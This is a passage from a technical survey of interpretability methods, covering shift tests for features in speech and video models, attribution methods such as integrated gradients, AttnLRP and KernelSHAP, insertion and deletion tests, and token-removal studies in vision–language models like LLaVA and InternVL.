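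Meghanani and Hain wanted to train a model that removes noise from speech. The usual training loss compares HuBERT's vectors for the cleaned and the original recording, and a model can lower it partly by matching information about position. They added silence to prevent this, but it barely helped. With outdoor noise, the word error rate fell from 9.19 to 9.11 percent, while the error rate for speech sounds rose from 6.78 to 6.85 percent. They think the abrupt edge between silence and speech may disturb HuBERT's vectors.

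This would also be a problem when testing features. If HuBERT normalises its first layer over the whole recording, as wav2vec 2.0 does, the added silence could slightly change every frame. Cutting two overlapping windows from one long recording, as Ro and colleagues do with images, avoids adding silence.

A shift test on Whisper should also keep the segment at 30 seconds, for example by adding half a second of silence at the start and removing half a second from the end. Silence normally fills any gap at the end of the segment, and the model adds a fixed embedding at each position. *Moonshine* (2024) reports that when the silence was left out, a small English version of Whisper had a word error rate of 107.38 percent with the embeddings for the start of the segment and 18.45 percent with those for the end. The rate can exceed 100 percent because extra words count as errors. Even the lower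 rate was more than three times the normal one.

In *Speaking Clearly*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a vowel should have the same representation wherever it occurs in a recording, and that Whisper's position embeddings work against this. They removed the embeddings from its encoder, left the other weights unchanged, and trained a separate network to rebuild speech from the encoder's output. Removing the embeddings raised the rebuilt speech's score on a standard quality measure from 1.24 to 2.95. The original recordings in their later tests score about 4.5. Position embeddings clearly have a large effect on Whisper's final vectors. But removing them also changes how attention works throughout the encoder, so we can't tell from this result how far any feature would move if the same sound came later.

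A model without position embeddings would make a good control. *Moonshine v2* (2026) describes a speech encoder that has none and limits attention to a short sliding window, so it applies the same calculation at every moment. Delaying the audio by a whole number of frames should therefore shift the vectors along the sequence without changing their values, except near the ends of the recording. If a feature failed the test on this encoder, the likely cause would be an alignment error or an SAE that selects features across a whole batch.

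The comparison is easier for sound than for images. In one dimension, the earth mover's distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the running totals of the two rescaled curves. If a feature's activation is split equally between frames 1 and 2 before the delay, and between frames 2 and 3 after realignment, the running totals are 0.5, 1, 1 and 0, 0.5, 1, and the differences add up to one frame, or 20 milliseconds.

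This distance should be reported in milliseconds. If it were divided by the length of the recording, as the CDS divides by the diagonal, a peak that moves by five frames in a ten-second recording of 500 frames would score only 0.01. Those five frames last 100 milliseconds, which is longer than many speech sounds. Some blur is also likely in deeper layers, because *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) found that Whisper's later layers reflect longer stretches of sound in less detail.

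### Shifts shorter than a frame

Delaying a recording by a fraction of a frame slightly changes the sound each frame starts from, which tests whether a model can locate boundaries more finely than one frame. Zolkepli added 5, 10 or 15 milliseconds of silence before each clip, using the version of Whisper fine-tuned to mark word boundaries. If the model could locate a boundary only to within a 20-millisecond frame, each predicted boundary would move by either 0 or 20 milliseconds. With a 10-millisecond delay, 72.0 percent moved by 7.5 to 12.5 milliseconds, and only 1.3 percent by about 0 or 20. The average error hardly changed.

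The encoder's frames must therefore contain information about timing within a frame, at least after this fine-tuning. A single feature may not be this precise, because the model can combine many features over several frames. Researchers could test a single feature by adding silence in steps of 5 milliseconds and checking whether its activation moves from one frame to the next gradually or all at once.

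Neural audio codecs are more sensitive to small shifts. O'Reilly, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *Code Drift*, shifted speech by up to 2 milliseconds and counted how many codes stayed the same. The codecs whose codes changed more tended to preserve sound quality better after 25 rounds of encoding and decoding. A likely reason is that their codes record fine timing, which a small shift changes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AudioCodecBench*, also used a 2-millisecond shift and found that codes changed more in codecs built only to reproduce sound than in codecs that also represent meaning. So a code that changes after a small shift may be correctly recording the new timing.

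In *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the test most similar to the shifted crops. They encoded 0.2-second slices of speech both alone and as part of the full recording, then counted the codes that matched. Only the audio surrounding each slice differed. At similar data rates, 47.43 percent of codes matched for EnCodec, 14.70 percent for SpeechTokenizer and 6.86 percent for FunCodec.

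These shares exaggerate how much the underlying vectors change. A codec picks the nearest entry in each codebook, so a tiny change in a vector can change which entry it picks, and every later level then has a different error to correct. In EnCodec, the first three levels matched in 61.49 percent of cases. To study features in a codec, it is better to compare the vectors before the codec picks entries. Liu and colleagues also trained a codec to give a slice similar vectors with and without its surroundings, which raised the share of matching codes to 71.03 percent.

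### Starting a video later

In video, starting the clip later is the equivalent of moving the frame. VideoMAE's tokens cover pairs of sampled frames, so the start has to move by a whole number of pairs. If the software samples every fourth frame, one pair corresponds to eight original frames. Starting eight original frames later leaves seven of the eight pairs with identical pixels, while starting four later would pair the sampled frames differently and change every token.

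Moving the start by only one pair has the same weakness as the one-patch shift, because a feature tied to a fixed time in the clip would be only one pair away from where the content moved. A shift of four pairs is more informative, though it leaves only half the clip to compare. A feature that represents a cup falling should then be active four pairs earlier, along with the fall. If it is active at the sixth pair in both clips, it is probably encoding time since the start.

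The test would be pointless with DINOv2, an image model that processes each frame on its own. A frame shared by two clips gets the same vectors wherever the clips begin, so every feature would pass as long as the SAE treats each vector separately.

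## Tracing a feature's activation back to the input

A shift test can't identify the cause of an activation, so researchers use attribution methods, which score every patch for its contribution to a chosen number. The scores form an attribution map. Most of these methods were designed to explain a classifier's output, such as its score for "dog", but they work for any number that a model computes from its input. To explain a feature, researchers choose its activation at one token, z_k(p). The calculation then involves only the SAE's encoder and the layers before it, because later layers can't affect the activation.

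*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presented an important forerunner, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), designed to show both where the evidence for an output is and what the model recognised there. CRP passes credit backwards from the output and, at a chosen layer, lets through only the credit belonging to one channel. For a photo of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary attribution map mainly highlighted the head. CRP separated channels for "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head from channels for "dots" on the body, and showed that the dots contributed most. But because CRP starts from the output, a channel that the classifier ignores gets no credit. To explain why a feature is active, whether or not the model uses it, attribution has to start from the feature.

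### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest score is the gradient ∂z/∂x_i of the activation z with respect to pixel value x_i, the same kind of derivative used to measure effective receptive fields. Multiplying it by x_i gives a rough estimate of the pixel's contribution. One backward pass computes the gradients for all the pixels.

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it can miss an input's contribution. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, although f would be 0 if x were 0.

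Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂z/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and x gets 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the activations on the input and on the baseline, a property called completeness:

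Σ IG_i = z(x) − z(x′)

Suppose a feature activates only when an image shows both spilled pills and a frowning face, so that z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ stands for the pills and x₂ for the face. Each variable is 1 when its region is visible and 0 when it is blank. With both regions visible, z = 1. On the path from the blank image to the full one, z stays at 0 until halfway and then rises to 1, so integrated gradients gives each region 0.5, and the scores add up to the activation. Multiplying the input by the gradient gives each region 1, for a total of 2, which is twice the activation.

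In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral. The pixel scores in each patch then have to be combined, and the way of combining them can change how the patches rank. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) gives a similar example for the entries of a vector, where one location has scores of 1 and −1 and another has 0.4 and 0.4. Adding the signed scores ranks the second location higher (0.8 against 0), but adding their absolute values ranks the first higher (2 against 0.8).

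### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with an amount of relevance equal to the activation and distributes it backwards one layer at a time. For a linear layer with z_j = Σ_i W_ji x_i + b_j, the basic rule is

R_i = Σ_j [W_ji x_i / (z_j + ε)] × R_j

where R is relevance and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a unit with no bias receives 3 from one input and 1 from another, and has a relevance of 2, the inputs get 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the biases and ε absorb. In the example with the pills and the face, each region gets 1 and the bias absorbs −1.

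Attention needs extra rules because it multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the input. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. For an attention output O = AV, the share of the weight A_ji is

R(A_ji) = Σ_p [A_ji V_ip / (2 O_jp + ε)] × R(O_jp)

and the same terms, added up over j instead of p, give the share of the value V_ip. Suppose an output of 4 comes from 0.75 × 4 and 0.25 × 4 and has a relevance of 4. The first weight and its value get 1.5 each, and the second pair get 0.5 each.

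The relevance of the weights then has to pass back through the softmax. If Z_i is the score that the softmax turns into the weight A_i, the rule is

R(Z_i) = Z_i × [R(A_i) − A_i Σ_j R(A_j)]

AttnLRP then divides each score's relevance equally between queries and keys. A patch can therefore get credit both for the information its value supplied and for the attention its key attracted. For vision transformers, AttnLRP also uses the γ-rule, a version of the linear rule that reduces noise by giving more weight to positive contributions.

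To test AttnLRP on the outputs of an ImageNet classifier, Achtibat and colleagues removed patches in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. The score is the area between the two resulting curves:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP, with the γ-rule | 6.19 |
| CP-LRP, with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP, without the γ-rule | 2.53 |
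| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| Input × gradient | 0.80 |
| Random order | 0.01 |

CP-LRP is an older variant that treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the values. Adding the γ-rule to it closed nearly the whole gap to AttnLRP, so AttnLRP's new attention rules made little difference for this model, though they mattered more for the language models in the study.

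LRP also has the theoretical weakness that its attributions can depend on the order in which a network performs its operations, even when the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. AttnLRP's rule gives the three inputs 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies the last two first. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 8 each either way.

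You and colleagues also compared the methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one input is removed. On text classification with BERT, CP-LRP agreed with these scores more closely than AttnLRP did, mostly because of the middle and late layers. But leave-one-out isn't a perfect standard. In the product example, it gives each number a score of 24, so the scores add up to three times the output. If either of two patches is enough to activate a feature, it gives both a score of zero.

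### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values without access to the inside of the model. A patch's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average change in activation when the patch is added, taken over every possible order of adding the patches. Calculating this exactly for 256 patches is infeasible, so KernelSHAP runs the model with many different sets of patches hidden and fits a linear regression that predicts the activation from which patches are visible. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) explains that, with the right weighting, the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values. In the example with the pills and the face, each region gets 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients, but the two methods don't always agree. If a function returns the smaller of two inputs, and those inputs are 1 and 3 with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients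 gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values divide it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

### CaFE

Han, Kim and Kwak's method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), traces a feature's activation back to patches of the input image, usually with AttnLRP. They trained an SAE for each layer of the vision transformer CLIP-ViT-L/14, using 500 million image patches. Their "Despair" feature, which was most active on a bare floor, comes from this work.

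The researchers report that the "Despair" feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. A "roaring face" feature requires eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth.

Kim and colleagues continued this work and described a feature for "three" at layer 22. The patches where it was most active seemed arbitrarily placed, but the attribution maps highlighted three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. They also made attribution maps for class-token features, and the map for one of these features highlighted green areas throughout the picture.

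The "three" example is striking, but many pictures contain three of something, and it would be easy to see a pattern in a map with three bright areas. A better test would be to add or remove one object and check whether the activation falls.

Han and colleagues counted about 14 percent of features at layer 22 as misplaced, but this figure is rough. They acknowledge that judging features by eye is subjective, and with only 100 features per layer, the true share could be anywhere from about 8 to 22 percent. They also looked at the first 100 features instead of a random sample. Their SAEs use Matryoshka grouping, which normally makes the first features learn the most general patterns, so the share could be quite different in the rest of the dictionary. Before layer 9, the few misplaced features were all class-token features, which aren't active at any patch.

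Ro, Choi and Kim's shift test classed a similar share of features, 15 percent, as unstable in a CLIP model of the same size. The SAEs and criteria were different, so the similarity could be a coincidence. Running both tests on one SAE would show whether they pick out the same features.

### Insertion and deletion tests

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the insertion and deletion tests for explanations of a classifier's output. For a feature, the insertion test works as follows:

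1. Start with a blank image.
2. Add patches from the original image, starting with the one that has the highest score.
3. Measure the feature's activation after each addition.
4. Calculate the area under the curve of activation against the share of patches added. A larger area means that the activation returned sooner.

The deletion test starts with the full image and removes the highest-scoring patches first. There, a smaller area is better.

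Suppose an image has four regions, and the "Despair" feature has an activation of 10 on the full image. Without both the pills and the face it is 0. With both it is 9, and adding the floor raises it to 10. The attribution map ranks the regions pills, face, floor, wall, while the activation map ranks them floor, wall, pills, face:

| Test | Ranking | Activation after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps | Area |
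|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Attribution | 0, 0, 9, 10, 10 | 0.60 |
| Insertion | Activation | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0.13 |
| Deletion | Attribution | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.13 |
| Deletion | Activation | 10, 9, 9, 0, 0 | 0.58 |

(To calculate the area, divide the activations by 10 and join the points with straight lines.)

Insertion mainly tests whether the chosen patches are enough to activate the feature, and deletion tests whether they are necessary. The two tests can give different results. If a picture has two piles of pills and either is enough to activate the feature, inserting one pile restores the activation, but deleting one has no effect.

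Han and colleagues used the insertion test to compare CaFE with a ranking by activation, and CaFE restored the activation faster across the layers. AttnLRP was the best of the attribution methods they tried. CaFE had a small advantage even for features that were active in the right place. Kim and colleagues report that integrated gradients performed almost as well as AttnLRP. In a separate test that traced concepts in one layer of a convolutional network to concepts in an earlier layer, integrated gradients did best. The choice of method should therefore depend on the model and the task.

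### Is the comparison fair?

Many researchers name features from their most active patches, but the test shows that those patches often aren't enough to activate the feature. A test of causes does favour attribution, since an activation map isn't designed to find causes. The comparison with integrated gradients and KernelSHAP is harder to dismiss as circular, because both methods compare the image with a baseline, much as the test does, and AttnLRP still did better. A useful extra control would be to insert the patches of the main object first, using an outline drawn by a person. If this did as well as CaFE, the attribution map would add little to what people could guess.

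A more serious objection is that CLIP wasn't trained on mostly blank images. With 10 percent of the patches inserted, about 230 of the 256 are still blank. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a picture on a plain canvas can look like a balloon to a classifier, so for insertion they used a blurred canvas, which has fewer sharp edges. A feature for edges or round shapes could similarly respond to the outline of the inserted patches.

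Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured the problem for classifiers. About 80 percent of the insertion score came from steps where the image was far from the model's normal data, whereas 80 percent of the deletion score came from steps where the image was still fairly normal. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for a similar reason and notes that insertion gives higher scores to more spread-out maps.

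When Picard and colleagues changed what replaced the deleted pixels, the deletion test's ranking of attribution methods changed substantially. Insertion rankings were more stable, but the researchers suspect this is because the insertion test gives higher scores to methods that quickly make the image look normal again.

They also proved that the best method depends on the replacement, even for a simple linear model. Integrated gradients and input × gradient are among the best methods when zeros replace the pixels, while the plain gradient is among the best when the test adds random noise instead. CaFE's advantage would therefore be more convincing if it held for both tests and several replacements.

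With vision transformers, researchers can also remove a patch's token from the sequence instead of painting over its pixels. This avoids artificial edges, though the model still receives an unusually short sequence. The most direct check is to edit the photo, for example by replacing the pills with matching floor, and see whether the "Despair" activation disappears.

### Choosing a baseline

The baseline also affects the attribution map. With integrated gradients, a pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline always gets zero attribution, because x_i − x′_i = 0. With a black baseline, completely black pixels would get no credit for activating a black fur feature. A white baseline would solve this but create the same problem for white fur. Even "zero" is ambiguous, because most software subtracts the average colour before passing an image to the model, so zero then means a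 greyish colour, not black.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the output is close to zero. For a feature, this means first measuring its activation on the baseline. If a "plain background" feature has an activation of 4 on a blank baseline image and 5 on a photo, the scores add up to 1, so the map accounts for only a fifth of the feature's activation on the photo.

Picard and colleagues found that the classifier confidently predicted a class for most of the baselines they tested, even with nothing else in the image. None of the standard baselines removed the information while keeping the image reasonably normal. The baseline they propose, an image generated so that the model's second-to-last layer is zero, did better on both counts. For a feature in a middle layer, researchers could try a similar image that sets the activations of that layer's SAE close to zero.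 Until there is a standard choice, it is sensible to calculate each map with several baselines and trust only the regions that stand out in all of them.

### One token or the whole map

An attribution map can explain a feature's activation at one token or its total over the image. Suppose a "dog" feature has an activation of 10 on a patch of lawn and 8 on each of 20 patches showing the dog. The lawn patch contributes only 6 percent of the total of 170. Tracing the total would help researchers name the feature, but to learn why it was active on the lawn, they would have to trace that patch's token alone. With integrated gradients, the maps for the separate tokens add up to the map for the total, so researchers can report both.

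The choice of where to measure the activation also matters in an insertion test, because the activation could return at a different token. In Ro and colleagues' experiments, moving the frame by just one patch made high-norm tokens appear several patches away, and a mostly blank image is a much bigger change. Researchers who measure only the original token could conclude that the inserted patches don't activate the feature even though it is active elsewhere, while taking the highest activation anywhere could hide the fact that it has moved.

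Completeness can fail for SAEs with TopK selection, because it assumes that the activation changes continuously, and under TopK the activation can jump when the feature becomes one of the k strongest. If it jumps from 0 to 2 and then rises smoothly to 5, integrated gradients leaves out the jump, and the scores add up to 3 instead of 5. Tracing the feature's value before the selection avoids this.

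### Silence as a baseline

For sound, the usual baseline is silence. *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier* (2026) uses a waveform of zeros and compares the attribution scores with the labelled times of each sound. The classifier takes the maximum over time of each of 2,048 channels, so each channel's pooled value depends only on the moment when the channel is strongest. The scores for a three-second bark could therefore cluster in a few short bursts, even if the method works perfectly.

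*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) also uses silence. When it scores a spectrogram or the output of the convolution layers, it converts the silent waveform to the same representation, because silence isn't necessarily zero there. It sums the waveform scores over 20-millisecond frames, or averages the scores over words timed by forced alignment. Positive and negative scores can cancel within a frame, as they can within an image patch.

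Both studies explain a classifier's output, but the same baseline would work for a single feature. Silence is a fairly natural input for Whisper, which pads the end of short recordings with it. Silence suits wav2vec 2.0 less well because that model's normalisation would rescale a short piece of speech inserted into it.

Cutting up a recording also creates sounds that weren't in the original. *Listening with Attention* (2026) warns that simple masking can break the continuity of speech. This would be a particular problem for the HuBERT feature that seems to mark the start of speech, because every inserted piece would begin with a sudden change from silence to sound. Using whole words, or fading each piece in and out, should reduce the problem.

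### Frozen frames

A black clip can serve as a baseline for video, but repeating a single frame gives a better test of whether a feature depends on change over time. *Moving Forward with Video Saliency* (October 2026) uses a repeated frame to study a model that predicts where people look in videos. The paper notes that the model never saw repeated frames in training, so part of the drop in performance could come from the unfamiliar input.

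The paper handles this by comparing two datasets, LEDOV and SalTempto. Even if the strange input caused the whole drop on LEDOV and had an equally large effect on SalTempto, at least 0.22 bits of the drop on SalTempto would still be due to information from other frames. Researchers could do the same for a feature by first measuring how much its activation changes on clips where almost nothing moves.

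A frozen clip can also be the baseline for integrated gradients. Suppose a feature for "falling" has an activation of 8 on the real clip and 5 on a clip that repeats its middle frame. The scores add up to 3, the difference that the other frames make. The middle frame gets zero because it is the same in both clips, even though it may be responsible for much of the remaining 5. The images along the path are also unnatural, since each blends two frames and shows a moving object faintly in two places.

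## Removing and decoding image tokens in vision–language models

An attribution map can show what activated a feature at an image token, but the model may not use that token. This is hard to check when a vision–language model answers in words, because words have no position in the picture. If the answer is "a dog", the information could come from the tokens over the dog, from background tokens that carry information about the whole scene, or from a guess based on a leash and a food bowl in the picture. Researchers test these possibilities by removing image tokens and checking whether the answer changes. They also decode individual tokens into words to find out what each token contains.

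### How image tokens enter the language model

The vision encoder produces one vector per patch. A small learned network, the connector, then converts each vector into one of the same length as the language model's word vectors. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, write the language model's input as

H⁰ = (v_1, …, v_N, t_1, …, t_M)

where the v's are image tokens and the t's are the text tokens of the instruction. In LLaVA-1.5, N is 576. From here on, the language model applies the same layers to both kinds of token.

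The order matters because in these language models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that an image token therefore can't contain anything about a question that comes after it. A feature's activation map over the image tokens is the same whether the user asks about the dog or the lawn.

The rule also limits mixing between patches. Inside the language model, the token for the top left patch can't draw on any other patch, while the token for the bottom right patch can draw on all of them. A feature that first appears on a patch in these layers may depend on anything earlier in the sequence, but not on later patches. The vision encoder has no such limit, so the tokens may already contain information from the whole picture when they reach the language model.

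### Replacing the tokens over an object

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, ran an early test of where LLaVA-1.5 stores information about an object. They replaced selected image tokens with an average token calculated from 50,000 ImageNet photos. This removes the information specific to each patch while keeping the input close to what the language model normally receives.

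They used simple photos from COCO, a dataset with outlined objects. Each photo had fewer than four labelled objects, including one small object that was the only one of its kind. They kept a photo only if the model identified this object in the original but not when noise covered it. They then tested the model by having it describe the image, by asking whether the object was present, and, for 100 photos, by asking a specific question such as "What is on the bed?". These are the percentages of correct answers that became wrong:

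| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Specific question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Object and two rings of tokens | 60 | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 |
| Highest integrated gradients | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| High-norm | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.3 |

Replacing the object's tokens and their neighbours hurt LLaVA's performance far more than replacing 40 random tokens. Much of the information LLaVA needs is therefore in or near the object's patches.

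These failure rates probably come from about 39 photos, although 4,318 passed the filter. The description failure rates for the three sets of object tokens correspond to 13, 28 and 30 out of 39, and the yes-or-no failure rates are also multiples of 1/39. With so few photos, the true rates behind the measured 33 and 72 percent could be roughly 21 to 49 percent and 56 to 83 percent. A related model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern, apparently on several hundred photos. Its description failure rate rose from 47.5 to 82.9 percent when the researchers also removed adjacent tokens.

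There are two likely reasons the adjacent tokens matter so much. Attention in the vision encoder may have spread information about the object to them, or the set of object tokens may have missed patches that the object only partly covers, leaving pieces of it for the model to recognise. A later study with a stricter rule for choosing the tokens helps distinguish between these explanations.

### Guesses from context

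In that study, Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested InternVL-3.5 and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. They also used COCO photos, but controlled for guessing differently. For each photo, they made a copy in which an inpainting model replaced the object with plausible background. They kept a pair only if a model identified the object in the original and not in the copy. Of 6,403 objects, 2,248 passed for all three models.

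When asked whether the missing object was in the erased copy, the three models wrongly answered yes in 56 to 70 percent of cases. When asked to list all the objects, they still named the missing one in 27 to 45 percent. Because models guess this often, a correct answer without a control of this kind is poor evidence that the model used the object's tokens.

Inpainting is probably a better control than noise. A block of noise looks strange, so a model might answer no because something is covering the spot, even though it might answer yes based on context if the photo looked normal. Inpainting can leave shadows or reflections behind, but these would make the model wrongly answer yes, and the filter would then remove the photo.

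The filter keeps photos in which the context isn't enough to identify the object. The experiments may therefore overstate how much models depend on an object's tokens in everyday photos, where, for example, a keyboard and a monitor make a mouse easy to guess.

### Interiors, edges and high-norm tokens

Schaumlöffel and colleagues gave each model two tasks: listing the objects in the image and giving the coordinates of a box around one of them. For the second task, the score is the average share of boxes whose IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. As in the earlier study, they replaced tokens with an average token at the point where they enter the language model. These are the scores in percent:

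| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-7B, box | LLaVA-7B, naming | InternVL, box | InternVL, naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 58.1 | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Object without its outer ring | 31.7 | 55.3 | 72.4 | 81.9 |
| Object | 5.9 | 19.4 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 0.7 | 11.3 | 3.8 | 23.7 |
| Highest integrated gradients | 15.8 | 44.0 | 16.2 | 71.0 |
| Random | 35.1 | 56.6 | 70.5 | 83.0 |
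| High-norm | 35.1 | 59.5 | 72.6 | 83.4 |

(The rows for integrated gradients and random tokens cover 8 percent of the tokens in LLaVA and 16 percent in InternVL, roughly matching the size of the objects.)

In this study, an object's tokens include every patch that overlaps its outline by at least one pixel. Replacing them removed two-thirds of LLaVA-7B's correct names, compared with one-third of its correct descriptions in the earlier study. The figures aren't directly comparable because the objects were also larger, but they suggest that the earlier selection left out part of the object's edge.

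The second row of the table supports this. Replacing an object's interior tokens but leaving a ring one token wide at its edge hardly affected either task. The edge tokens are enough for the model to name the object, so a selection that misses a few of them could make the object's tokens seem much less important than they are.

Missed edges probably don't explain everything. Under the one-pixel rule, the adjacent tokens contain no part of the object if the outlines are accurate, yet replacing them as well as the object's own tokens reduced how often the model named the object from 19.4 to 11.3 percent. Some information may have spread to the adjacent tokens, or the model may have lost useful context, such as the plate under a slice of cake. A direct test would start with the inpainted photo's tokens and replace only the adjacent ones with those from the original photo. If the model then named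 the object, the information must have spread.

High-norm tokens can hold information about the whole image, but replacing them made almost no difference to either task in any of the models (last row of the table). The language model therefore doesn't seem to need them to name and locate objects, which probes could not have shown. A bright spot for an "aircraft" feature on a high-norm sky token could be real without contributing to the answer "aircraft".

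The result has two limits. The tasks concern single objects, so questions about lighting, style or scene type may still depend on these tokens. Both studies also selected tokens whose norms were more than two standard deviations above the mean, apparently measured after the connector. The connector can change a token's norm, so these may not be the tokens with unusually high norms in the vision encoder.

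### Copying and shuffling an object's tokens

To learn how a model decides where an object ends, Schaumlöffel and colleagues enlarged objects by copying random tokens from inside the object onto the ring of background around it. In a photo of a face, for example, a token from the eye could end up below the mouth. The predicted box grew with the object. With one added ring, it agreed best with the true box enlarged by one ring, and with two added rings, it agreed best with the true box enlarged by two.

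They conclude that the model treats an object as a container: tokens with the right content mark out an area, and their arrangement inside it is largely irrelevant. Randomly rearranging the tokens within each object tests the second part of this claim:

| Box score | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Object tokens shuffled | 35.3 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
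| All image tokens shuffled | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

The claim holds for the LLaVA models. The paper describes the effect of shuffling the object as slight, but InternVL's score fell by almost half, so the arrangement matters for this model.

One possible reason is that InternVL's boxes were more precise than LLaVA's to begin with, so they had more precision to lose. InternVL's original score of 72.6 requires at least 18 percent of its boxes to pass the strictest threshold, an IoU of 0.9. If shuffling blurred the object's border so that every box still passed 0.5 but few passed 0.7, the score would fall to about 33. InternVL might therefore still find the right area and lose only precision. Separate scores for the three thresholds would show whether this happened.

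Naming did not depend on the arrangement in any model. Even shuffling the whole image lowered InternVL's score only from 83.3 to 81.2 percent and raised LLaVA-7B's from 58.1 to 62.4. A feature for "ear" could therefore be active on the right patch without the patch's position affecting the answer "dog". Position might matter for a question such as "Which ear is bent?", but these experiments didn't test such questions.

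### Removing only one copy of an object

Because InternVL receives both tiles and a thumbnail, most objects appear twice. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the object's tokens in each view separately. These are the drops in percentage points:

| Object tokens replaced in | Box | Naming |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| Thumbnail | 36.4 | 9.5 |
| Both | 61.4 | 50.1 |

The thumbnail is clearly more important for boxes. For naming, the drops from removing each view alone add up to 16.1 points, far less than the 50.1-point drop from removing both. Schaumlöffel and colleagues interpret this as synergy between the views, but one would also expect it if either view is usually enough for naming, which would make the views largely redundant for that task.

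For objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels, removing the thumbnail tokens lowered the box score by 64.8 points and removing the tile tokens lowered it by 54.3, so the model seems to need both. For objects larger than 96 × 96 pixels, by contrast, removing the tile tokens raised the score by 6.5 points.

A feature ablation therefore has to cover both copies of the image. Suppressing a "cat" feature only in the tiles might leave the answer unchanged because the model can still use the thumbnail. An unchanged answer would then not show that the model ignores the feature.

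### How the model recovers positions

To give the coordinates of a box, the language model has to know where each token comes from in the image. The image tokens may contain this information, since the vision encoder adds a position embedding to each patch. Li and colleagues plotted the position embeddings of LLaVA-1.5's encoder in two dimensions and found distinct rows and columns.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict a token's row and column from its vector at each layer. The predictions were good in the early layers of the vision encoder but poor by its last layers. After the connector, only the four corners of the image were still easy to identify. Accuracy then rose quickly in the language model, peaking around layers 12 and 13 in the two LLaVA models and layer 7 in InternVL.

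The language model therefore seems to rebuild the grid from the order of the tokens. Given the row length, it can determine a token's row and column from its place in the sequence. The corners may help it find the row length, and the classifiers were also more accurate near the ends of rows. The shuffling experiment fits this explanation. With all the image tokens in random order, LLaVA-7B's box score was 1.9 percent, which suggests that the vectors themselves carried little usable information about position.

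The location of a feature from the last layers of the vision encoder on an activation map therefore comes from the token's place in the sequence, and the vector itself may contain almost no information about it. But in the middle layers of the language model, some features may directly represent a position, such as "left side of the picture".

### When image tokens stop mattering

Even the right image token is useful only up to a certain layer, because its information gradually passes to later tokens. Neo and colleagues traced this in LLaVA-1.5 by blocking attention between chosen tokens, using their 100 specific questions. They first stopped information from passing directly from the object and its adjacent tokens to the last token before the answer. Blocking this in every layer left 67 percent of normal performance, and blocking it only in layers 15 to 24 left 82 percent. Much of the information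 must therefore reach the answer indirectly, perhaps through the words of the question.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked every token after the image from attending to the object, a few layers at a time. This did the most damage in the early and middle layers of LLaVA and in the middle and later layers of InternVL. The LLaVA results are consistent with each other if the words of the question collect information about the object first and the last token collects some more later.

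They then searched for the attention heads responsible, using 50 pairs of original and inpainted photos. They copied one head's output at the prompt tokens from the run with the object into the run without it and calculated

MF = (P_base − P_patched) / (P_base − P_source)

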